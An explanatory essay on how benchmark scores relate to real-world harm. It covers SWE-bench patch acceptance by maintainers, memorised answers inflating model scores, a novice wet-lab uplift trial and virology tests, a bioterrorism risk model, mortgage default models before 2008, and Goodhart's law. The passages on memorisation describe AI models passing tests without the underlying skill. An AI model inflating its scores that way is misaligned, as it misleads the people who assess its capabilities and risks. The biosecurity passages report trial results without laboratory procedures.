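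An engineer who reads the patches can catch problems that no automated test covers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 Verified tasks from three projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

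The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their judgments were stricter or less consistent than the original decisions. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

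Reviewers rejected some patches for poor code quality and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. Poor style doesn't make malware less dangerous, although code that nobody can maintain does limit the automation of AI research. A 24-point correction is therefore too large for some rows of a risk table.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI found far more such cases, but it had deliberately examined tasks that models often fail.

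A table can stay accurate despite a constant gap between scores and usefulness, because experts can allow for the gap when they make their estimates. If the gap grows, old estimates become too high for new scores. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. This is only weak evidence that the gap grew, though there is good evidence that Verified scores exaggerate usefulness.

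The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. METR still connects the results to its earlier trial, in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of Verified.

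### A rise from 60% to 80%

A hypothetical example shows how score inflation affects a table. An older model solves 300 of a benchmark's 500 tasks without having trained on the answers, and a newer one solves 400. Half of the 100 extra successes come from tasks whose answers were in the newer model's training data. The damage figures use the attack from the first section, which was expected to cause $20 million in damage a year without AI.

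| Benchmark score | Chance that the attack step succeeds | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | $24 million |
| 70% | 27% | $27 million |
| 80% | 33% | $33 million |

The newer model's reported score puts it in the 80% row of the table, but its skill matches the 70% row. The estimate of extra damage from AI is therefore $13 million a year, when it should be $7 million.

The owner could test the model on new tasks of the same difficulty, but would need many of them. If the model solves 70 of 100 new tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%, which barely excludes 80%.

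The new tasks can also hide the leak if they are better made than the old ones. Suppose 75 of the original 500 tasks have tests that reject correct answers. The 350 tasks the newer model solved without the leak are 82% of the 425 sound tasks. It would also score about 82% on new tasks without faults, so the owner would see no sign of inflation. The owner can detect the inflation by testing the older model on the same new tasks. The older model scores 71%, so the improvement between the models is about 12 points on the new tasks, compared with 20 on the old benchmark.

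### Evidence that most of the gain was real

Anthropic used a similar comparison to defend Mythos Preview's scores. An AI auditor estimated how likely each patch was to come from memory, looking for signs such as distinctive comments copied from the original fix. Anthropic then removed every task on which any model's patch seemed likely to be memorized and compared the models again. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the reference setting removed 8–15% of each benchmark and narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original lead was 13.1 points on Verified and 24.4 on Pro, and it remained substantial at every setting.

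The filter could miss a model that remembers what the hidden tests require but writes its own code. Anthropic also saw a pattern consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. But the model made similar gains on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which were not in any training data. It also scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which was held after its training data ended, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Because the Olympiad tests mathematics, this result supports a large general improvement more than it supports any particular coding score.

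Anthropic's results on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, show that training on a benchmark's questions and answers need not inflate a model's score much. Most of CharXiv's were in Anthropic's training data. When the company altered 100 questions so that the answers changed, Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals.

An independent comparison, *How good is Mythos?*, is less favourable to the SWE-bench results. It puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, but only a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks, and raises memorisation as a possible concern. The larger lead on Pro could also mean that the model is unusually good at coding.

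Cursor's sealed runs give the most direct estimate of how much of the rise on Pro was real. Over eight months, the unsealed score rose 64 points from 23.3%. Without retrieval, the score was 73.0%, a rise of almost 50 points, or nearly four-fifths of the unsealed rise. The 14-point difference is larger than the gap between two rows in the invented table. The real gain may be somewhat smaller than 50 points, because sealing the history doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

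## Biology tests and a laboratory trial with novices

Most of the rise on SWE-bench Pro reflected real skill, but such a gain increases the chance of harm only if people were failing to cause harm because they lacked that skill. This is uncertain in biology, because AI models now beat most experts on written virology questions, but making a virus also takes weeks of careful manual work. In a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, novices who had AI models were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than novices who had only the internet.

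### What the written tests ask

Three tests come up most often in debates about AI and biological weapons. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on background knowledge. Ho and Berg (2025) liken it to a science quiz in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. LAB-Bench covers skills that biologists use in research, and its protocol questions are about correcting a laboratory procedure. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tests the ability to diagnose and fix problems in experiments, and contains no explicitly hazardous material. By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated, but not the VCT.

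VCT scores are low partly because of the format. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. With four statements, random guessing is right about 6% of the time. The human scores below come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), and the models' scores come from *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times).

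| Who took the VCT | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists | 22.2% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI models | 27.7% |
| Leading models alone, May 2026 | 55–61% |

A score of 60% can still rise well above that level, so the VCT isn't saturated in the sense used for Cybench. But it stopped being useful as a rule-out test much earlier, when models overtook the experts. A virologist who fills in a score-to-harm table knows what colleagues who score 22% can do in a laboratory. Nobody has worked with individual virologists who score 60%, so that row is harder to judge, even though the benchmark can still measure scores that high.

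The row's label must also state the version of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a 279-question version and drops the 172 questions that need images, leaving 107. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107, close to their score above, but a model that reads text better than images could score quite differently with and without the image questions.

Questions within a test also saturate at different times. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's skill together. They found that many tasks no longer provided information about the best models. A harder group still did, and recent gains were concentrated in these tasks, which in theory matter more for real risks. The owner of a table could therefore keep it informative for longer by using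 only the harder questions, but the experts would have to give new estimates for those scores.

### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Active Site gave 77 of them, chosen at random, the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

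The organisers gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work alone, though they could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence, a safer stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The success rates for single tasks are from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

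| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus that can't replicate by itself (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group also got further through the procedures, and a higher share of its participants completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, but the difference for growing cells becomes significant when the analysis includes only people who attended at least 35 sessions.

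### What nine completions can exclude

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI having any effect from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

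A standard calculation from the same counts gives a range from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. That range excludes the 15-point gain that experts and skilled forecasters had predicted before the trial. They expected 12% to finish without AI and 27% with it.

The trial can't exclude a smaller but still worrying effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial of this size with so few completions would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. For a tripling, the chance would have been 73%. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected.

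Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the tasks with more successes to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability of some benefit. (The upper limit matches the one above by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it still makes a large benefit from the models of mid-2025 unlikely.

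The 1.42 is also easy to misuse in a risk model that multiplies steps. Applying it to each of the three core tasks would give a factor of 2.9 for the whole sequence, but the same Bayesian model estimates 1.32, with an interval that also includes no effect.

### Large gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains in a study done entirely on computers. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, some with AI and some without. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills mostly did one coding or design task each, with or without AI. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The paper calls this "4.16× more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5.

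On the VCT, novices with AI beat the experts. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The samples were also small, and participants knew whether they had AI.

A more basic limit is that a person can do well on a written test by copying a model's answers. On the LAB-Bench questions, novices with AI scored 42% and the models alone 61%, so many participants would have done better by copying more. The novices' gain from AI therefore comes largely from the skill that the benchmark already measures in the model, and is weak evidence of what someone can do in a laboratory. In the one design task where participants had already received the key scientific paper, AI made no clear difference.

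### Why further gains may matter little, or a great deal

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that is hard to learn from text, such as how to move liquid without contaminating it or recognise unhealthy cells by sight. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Novices also had trouble judging the advice they received. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

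Suppose a novice succeeds only if the advice is right and they can carry it out, and the chance of carrying it out is 5%. If a model's advice went from being right half the time to always being right, a written test would show a large improvement, but the novice's chance of success would rise only from 2.5% to 5%. If the model could later watch through a camera and correct the novice's technique, the chance of carrying out the advice might rise to 50%. The overall chance of success would then also be 50%, with no change in the written score.

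Advice alone can also have a sudden effect when a procedure involves many decisions. If there are 20, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time gets all of them right only 12% of the time. At 99%, it gets them all right 82% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the procedure, which is too strict for a trial with unlimited attempts. But the calculation shows why the last few points on a test may matter more than all the earlier ones, and a nearly saturated test measures those last points worst.

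The trial's records suggest that bad advice held people back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, worked with researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND to compare the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, a step done entirely on paper or on a screen. The trial had recorded 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as requesting the right ones. But many of them had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 used the right pieces with a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

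If 41% of all 60 had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task, roughly twice the actual number. If these extra people had also completed the other core tasks at the same rate as the original 12, completion of the core sequence would have risen from 5.2% to almost 11%. Both assumptions are generous, since those who chose the right pieces may also have been better at lab work. But if they hold, correcting one kind of mistake could double the completion rate. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

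Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also writing for SecureBio, argue that tacit knowledge is a spectrum rather than a single obstacle. It ranges from routine techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, to expert judgement about new kinds of failure, which takes years. The trial partly supports them, because 55% of the internet group, working without AI, learned to keep cells alive. Yet few participants in either group completed the two other core tasks, so experience with some techniques wasn't enough to complete the whole sequence.

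Models themselves still seem weak at judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a company's test not to be confused with LAB-Bench, gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it. Each agent had only one run per task, and the projects came from drug discovery and genomics, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice with a known procedure would need.

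Other new tests come closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out alone. These tests can reveal some of the abilities that the VCT leaves out (z in the formula behind the table), but they don't show whether a novice could follow the model's advice.

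### From a trial result to an annual probability

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), tried to calculate what such capabilities would mean for society. He considered one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group causes an epidemic. He combined case studies, comparable events in other fields, expert interviews and a forecasting survey into a model with six inputs. He estimated several of the inputs separately for biologists with doctorates, other science and technology graduates, and everyone else.

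In Righetti's main AI scenario, a randomised trial shows that AI enables an additional 10% of science and technology graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel judges that AI helps to produce satisfactory attack plans. The table shows how his inputs change for those graduates and what a full score on a written biology test would tell us about each input.

| Input | Without AI → both findings met | What a full score reveals |
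|---|---|---|
| Number of people in the group | About 20 million, unchanged | Nothing |
| Share able to make the virus | 1% → 11% | That written advice is good; not how many more people could succeed |
| Share whom others would catch or stop | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Share who would try in a year | 0.03 → 0.06 in a million | Nothing |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | About 20%, unchanged | Nothing |
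| Deaths in such an epidemic | About 2.5 million, unchanged | Nothing |

With these changes, and corresponding ones for the other groups, the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates of the probability were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

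A saturated test does not determine the share of people able to make the virus, and most of the calculation depends on how far that share rises. Righetti defines his threshold as the result of a trial, so he does not have to infer the share from a benchmark. This threshold is harder to misread than a row labelled with a VCT score, but until someone runs the trial, the model has no AI value for this input.

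The 2025 trial, which Righetti helped to run, nearly supplies one. His threshold of a 10-point gain lies above the range of −10 to +7, so the models of mid-2025 probably didn't meet it. The tasks were also easier than they would be in practice, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately.

Putting the trial's result into the model is less straightforward, because Righetti's starting figure is 1% and the trial's was 6.6%. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 2.62, the upper limit in the trial, the 1% becomes 2.6%. If AI instead adds 7 percentage points, also an upper limit from the trial, it becomes 8%. The increase therefore depends heavily on whether AI multiplies the starting figure or adds a fixed amount to it, and we can't determine which from the trial.

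### Two readings of the null result

On one reading, the written tests overstate the danger. By 2025, developers had added precautionary safeguards partly because of the scores, and people who knew the scores predicted an effect that the trial ruled out. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat afterwards. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI also came to think it helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

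The null result can also be read as weak evidence about current models. Participants had models from mid-2025 and four hours of training in using them, and they were not allowed to study outside the sessions. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though an AI model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. A more determined person could take longer and learn to use the tools better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

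Both readings can be right. The forecasts were too high for the models of mid-2025, so the owner of a table has good reason to lower the estimates in the row for those models. The trial gives much less reason to lower the estimates in the rows above, because better models can stop making the kind of mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. The internet group's 6.6% should stay useful longer, because it doesn't depend on any AI model. According to the METR essay, experts had previously disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI.

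No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by late November 2026. The METR essay proposes running one every six months to check the faster benchmark tests, and puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, less than its estimate of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Four new frontier models came out while that trial was running, so even a trial repeated without delay would describe models that developers had already replaced. A new trial would also need more than 400 people in each group, over five times as many as in 2025, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

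## Credit scores and mortgage defaults before 2008

The biology trial had only nine completions from which to estimate a novice's chance of success. Mortgage lenders can count defaults among hundreds of thousands of loans, so they don't have to ask experts how likely a borrower with a given credit score is to default. Yet in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, models that predicted default rates from American credit scores became badly wrong, even though credit bureaus hadn't changed how they computed the scores.

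### A table built by counting

The standard American credit score is the FICO score, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation, whose software produces it. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) describes it as a summary of a person's borrowing history, such as the types of credit they use and how much they owe. It does not include income or assets. It ranks people by their chance of credit trouble, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Nearly all scores lie between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

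To turn scores into probabilities, a lender sorts past loans into score bands and counts the defaults in each, as in this invented example.

| Score band | Loans | Defaults within two years | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700–739 | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| 660–699 | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| 620–659 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

This is a score-to-harm table that uses observed rates instead of expert estimates. But the lender can count defaults only among people who got a loan, so the 10% in the last row depends on how the lender chose among applicants with those scores as well as on the applicants themselves.

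### Why lenders stopped asking questions

Lenders used to choose borrowers partly on "soft" information, meaning facts that an outsider can't verify. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives the examples of how secure the borrower's job is and whether they have large expenses coming up. "Hard" information includes the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the home's value.

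Securitisation made soft information less valuable to lenders. In securitisation, a lender sells its loans to an issuer, which pools them and sells investors the right to the repayments. If a borrower then defaults, the investors lose money and the lender usually doesn't. The securitised share of subprime loans, which go mostly to people with recent credit problems, rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

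Suppose that interviewing an applicant costs a lender $500 and avoids $1,000 in expected losses. A lender that sells 35% of its loans, about the subprime average for 1997–2000, bears 65% of the losses, so the interview saves it $650 and is worth doing. If it sells 70%, about the average from 2001 onwards, the interview saves it only $300 and isn't worth doing.

This can happen even when investors aren't naive. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, investors pay less for the loans because they expect lenders to skip the interview. A lender that still interviewed applicants couldn't prove it, so it would get the same low price.

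The effect on the table can be large. Suppose that 80% of applicants with a score of 640 have secure jobs and default 10% of the time, and the other 20% are about to lose their jobs and default 35% of the time. A lender that finds and rejects the second group has a default rate of 10% at this score, while one that doesn't ask about job security has a rate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 35% = 15%. Each score still summarizes the applicant's borrowing history as accurately as before, but the mix of other facts behind the score, which the formula in the first section calls z, has changed. This is an example of the Lucas critique, economists' warning that a statistical relationship may break when people's incentives change.

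Interest rates suggest that lenders stopped using soft information. When lenders use it, borrowers with the same score often pay different rates. In 1997, the score and loan-to-value ratio together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new subprime loans. By 2006, they explained about 50%.

### Old coefficients and new loans

To test how this affected predictions, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to about 267,500 securitised subprime loans to first-time home buyers from 1997–2000. The regression used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and several other loan terms to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within 24 months. They then applied the same coefficients to loans from later years.

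| Year of loan | Average score | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 611 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 624 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 637 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
| 2004 | 639 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 639 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 636 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

Average credit scores rose after 2001, and the predicted default rate fell. For loans made in 2006, the actual rate was more than four times the predicted rate. This understates the gap, because the data ended in May 2008, before some of those loans were two years old.

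The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, for whom soft information should matter most. This is only limited evidence that soft information explains the errors, because borrowers with low scores would have larger errors even if it played no role. In a logistic model, an equal rise in everyone's log-odds of default adds more percentage points for borrowers who were already risky.

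Comparing borrowers by their paperwork gives more convincing evidence. Some documented their income and assets in full, which left less for soft information to add. Rajan and colleagues fitted one model for these borrowers and another for the rest, and refitted both for each new year of loans using all earlier years. For 2006 loans, the models underpredicted defaults by 9.8 percentage points among fully documented borrowers and by 20.1 points among the rest. Both groups lived largely in the same postcode areas, so local house prices can't easily explain the difference. But for 2001 and 2002 loans the two errors were almost equal, so the loss of soft information probably doesn't explain much of the early underprediction.

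The team also ran a placebo test on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation grew rapidly. Models fitted to the preceding years were off by only about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

Falling house prices are a strong rival explanation for the errors on loans made after 2004, but they can't account for the errors on earlier loans, because national prices didn't drop below their level of two years before until August 2007. Refitting the model every year cut the error for 2006 loans from 25.5 points to 15.1, and adding the actual change in house prices over the next two years cut it to 6.1. The same two steps cut the error for 2005 loans from 14.7 points to 8.3 and then to 4.9. The house prices were state averages, so steeper local falls may explain some of the remaining error.

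Rajan and colleagues present evidence against two other explanations. The first is that borrowers learned to inflate their scores. Inflated scores should have dropped soon after the loan, but such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, while the largest errors were among those with low scores. The second is that cheaper capital led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers. Lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, and interest rates at a given score would have spread out, but they moved closer together.

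The industry was slow to adjust. Securities with the top AAA rating have a cushion because holders of lower-rated securities from the same pool take the first losses. Among pools of 2005 and 2006 loans, those with larger prediction errors had barely larger cushions, so the rating agencies either missed the change in the loans or ignored it. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

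### The jump at a score of 620

The comparison across years can't fully separate the effect of securitisation from everything else that changed after 2000. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) tried to isolate that effect by comparing borrowers just above and below a credit score of 620. According to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released research in the 1990s showing that about half of defaults came from borrowers with scores below 620. The industry adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, and the number of mortgages jumps at that score.

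Borrowers with credit scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky. If those at 621 default more often, it is probably because lenders treated the two groups differently. Keys and colleagues argued that investors bought loans more readily above 620, so lenders expected to sell those loans and checked the borrowers less carefully. Among securitised subprime loans, those just above 620 defaulted around 10–25% more often than those just below it. For example, if 10% of the loans just below 620 defaulted, 11–12.5% of those just above it would have.

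Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that screening changes at such cutoffs but dispute the cause. They trace the cutoffs to guidelines for lenders rather than for the firms that securitise loans. A lender that examines applicants below 620 more closely will reject more of the bad risks there, so the loans it makes just below the line will default less often than those just above it. This would happen even if the lender kept every loan. Bubb and Kaufman also found cutoffs where screening changed but the probability of securitisation did not. They conclude that evidence from cutoffs cannot show whether securitisation made lenders careless.

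The four economists behind the original study replied that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly pooled loans sold to private securitisers with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation. Three of the four later used data that also covered prime loans and loans that banks had kept, and again found that securitisation affected screening of subprime borrowers with little documentation (Keys, Seru and Vig, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, 2012).

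The cutoff evidence alone is therefore a doubtful basis for blaming securitisation. Both sides agree, though, that lenders screened people differently above and below 620, and that this was enough to give borrowers with slightly better scores a higher default rate. For anyone who uses a table of default rates, this matters more than why lenders screened differently.

### Default models also fail without a securitisation boom

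In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested whether the problem occurred only during the boom. They took millions of American mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016, fitted a model to each year's loans, and used it to predict defaults in every year. A model fitted to 2006 loans for home purchases predicted 37% too few defaults among 2007 loans. One fitted to 2007 loans predicted 363% too many defaults for 2015.

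The 2006 version of Kiefer and Mayock's model still predicted 12% too few defaults for 2007, even when they gave it the actual later house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment. The models also failed on loans made after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think that the link between what lenders record about a borrower and whether the borrower later defaults changes with the economy. If they are right, a change in the economy can make a table of default rates inaccurate, as securitisation can.

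### How lenders repair a table

Lenders look for such failures by back-testing, or comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. Kiefer and Mayock divide the difference by the actual number. In the invented table, the 660–699 band has a predicted default rate of 4%. If the actual rate is 6%, the prediction is a third too low. A lender should check each band separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. It should check the predicted rates as well as the ranking, since a model can rank borrowers correctly while getting the overall default rate badly wrong.

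The simplest correction adds the same amount to the log-odds of every prediction, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of default. To raise a 4% prediction to 6%, the lender adds 0.43, because the log-odds are −3.18 at 4% and −2.75 at 6%. This multiplies the odds for every prediction by about 1.53, which preserves the ranking and keeps every probability between 0 and 100%.

This changes the intercept of the model. If the error differs between bands, the lender can change the slope as well:

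new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Setting a = 0.43 and b = 1 gives the simple shift. If instead the safest band still defaults at 1% but the middle band has risen from 4% to 6%, fitting both points gives a = 1.38 and b = 1.30. The two repairs then predict different default rates for the riskiest band.

| Old prediction | After shifting the intercept | After changing intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|
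| 1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 18.6% |

Both repairs assume that the old model still gives each fact about a borrower the right weight relative to the others. Kiefer and Mayock found that this assumption can also fail. Compared with a loan-to-value ratio below 60%, having no down payment raised the chance of default by about 18 percentage points among 2007 loans but by less than 1 point among 2016 loans. When individual effects change this much, the lender has to refit the whole model.

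Lenders don't have to wait for defaults to notice that their applicants have changed. A population-stability check compares the share of applicants in each score band now, aᵢ, with the share when the lender built the table, eᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The index is zero if the shares are the same, and lenders commonly treat a value above 0.25 as a large shift. The average score in the subprime data rose from 603 in 2000 to 639 in 2005. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 70 points, that rise gives an index of about 0.25. A lender would have noticed the shift, but higher scores would suggest lower risk. The index doesn't use default data, so it can't show that borrowers with the same score have become riskier.

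Lenders also run a second model on the same applicants without using it to decide who gets a loan, and switch to it if it predicts better. This helps most when the second model uses different information, such as verified income. Kiefer and Mayock tried a random forest, a more flexible machine-learning method, on the same variables as their logistic regression, and it usually predicted worse. A second model is also hard to judge on applicants the lender rejects using the current one, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid.

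### Enough defaults, soon enough

All these repairs except the stability check need many observed outcomes. At a true default rate of 4%, the observed rate among 100 loans in a band has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so six defaults could easily be chance. With 1,000 loans the standard error is about 0.6 points, so an observed rate of 6% is strong evidence that the table is wrong. AI harm tables lack comparable data because few attacks are recorded, and the records seldom include the benchmark score of the model the attacker used.

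The outcomes also have to be known before the relationship changes again. A lender that counts defaults over 24 months has complete results for its 2005 loans only at the end of 2007, after making two more years of loans. In their yearly refits, Rajan and colleagues predicted 2006 defaults using the full results for 2005 loans, which no lender had at the time. Even with this advantage, their predictions were 15.1 points too low.

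Rajan and colleagues warn that using a longer loan history can make predictions worse, because it mixes loans made under different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad economic years generally made the logistic model more stable but did little for the random forest. Such a mix helps prepare a model for economic swings like those in the data, but not for a change in how lenders choose borrowers. Rajan and colleagues advise lenders and regulators to assume that risk is higher than the model predicts until the outcomes of enough loans made under the new conditions are known.

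## Money-supply targets in Britain: an indicator that failed once it was a target

From 1976 to 1987, British governments tried to control the indicator they relied on, whereas nobody was trying to control the average credit score when American default models broke down. They set targets for money-supply growth because faster money growth had seemed to go with higher spending and prices. In the 1980s money grew much faster than most of the targets allowed, but inflation fell anyway.

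### Why money looked like a predictor of inflation

A monetary aggregate is the total of everything that a particular definition counts as money. Narrow aggregates cover money people can spend directly, and broad ones add savings they can quickly make available to spend.

| Aggregate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| M0 | Notes and coins, plus the balances that banks hold at the Bank of England |
| M1 | Notes and coins, plus bank deposits that people can withdraw on demand |
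| Sterling M3 (£M3) | M1 plus the private sector's other sterling bank deposits |
| M4 | £M3 plus deposits with building societies (mutual lenders that finance home loans), minus the societies' own cash and bank deposits |

The link between an aggregate and prices is its velocity, the number of times a year that the average pound pays for part of the country's output:

M × V = P × Y

M is the amount of money, V is velocity, P is the price level and Y is real output. P × Y is nominal income, the country's total income at current prices. The equation is true by definition, because V is whatever number makes the two sides equal. It helps with prediction only if V changes in a regular way. If money grows by 10%, velocity rises by 1% and output grows by 2%, prices rise by about 9%. Economists call the demand for money stable when the amount people hold depends predictably on their incomes and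 on interest rates, which makes velocity predictable too.

Fforde (1982), in *Setting monetary objectives*, recalls that by the end of the 1960s Bank of England economists could use comprehensive monetary statistics for the first time. They found a fairly reliable link between broad money and nominal income, and inferred that moderate changes in interest rates would be enough to control broad money. Officials welcomed these findings because they already wanted to drop their direct limits on bank lending, but the data came from years when those limits were in force.

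### The breakdown after 1971 and Goodhart's remark

In late 1971 the authorities removed the limits, and the main banks gave up their agreements on interest rates. £M3 grew by an average of 6.1% a year from 1964 to 1970, according to the Bank of England's *Measures of broad money*, and by 19.6% a year from 1971 to 1974. Fforde writes that equations based on the statistics of the 1960s "proved useless" after the reforms.

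Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, commented on such breakdowns at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's copy of his own account, reports that several countries had chosen the aggregate with the most stable past relationship to nominal income, yet the worst breakdowns seemed to affect those aggregates. He said that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside and based it on limited evidence. Others later turned it into the general rule known as Goodhart's law.

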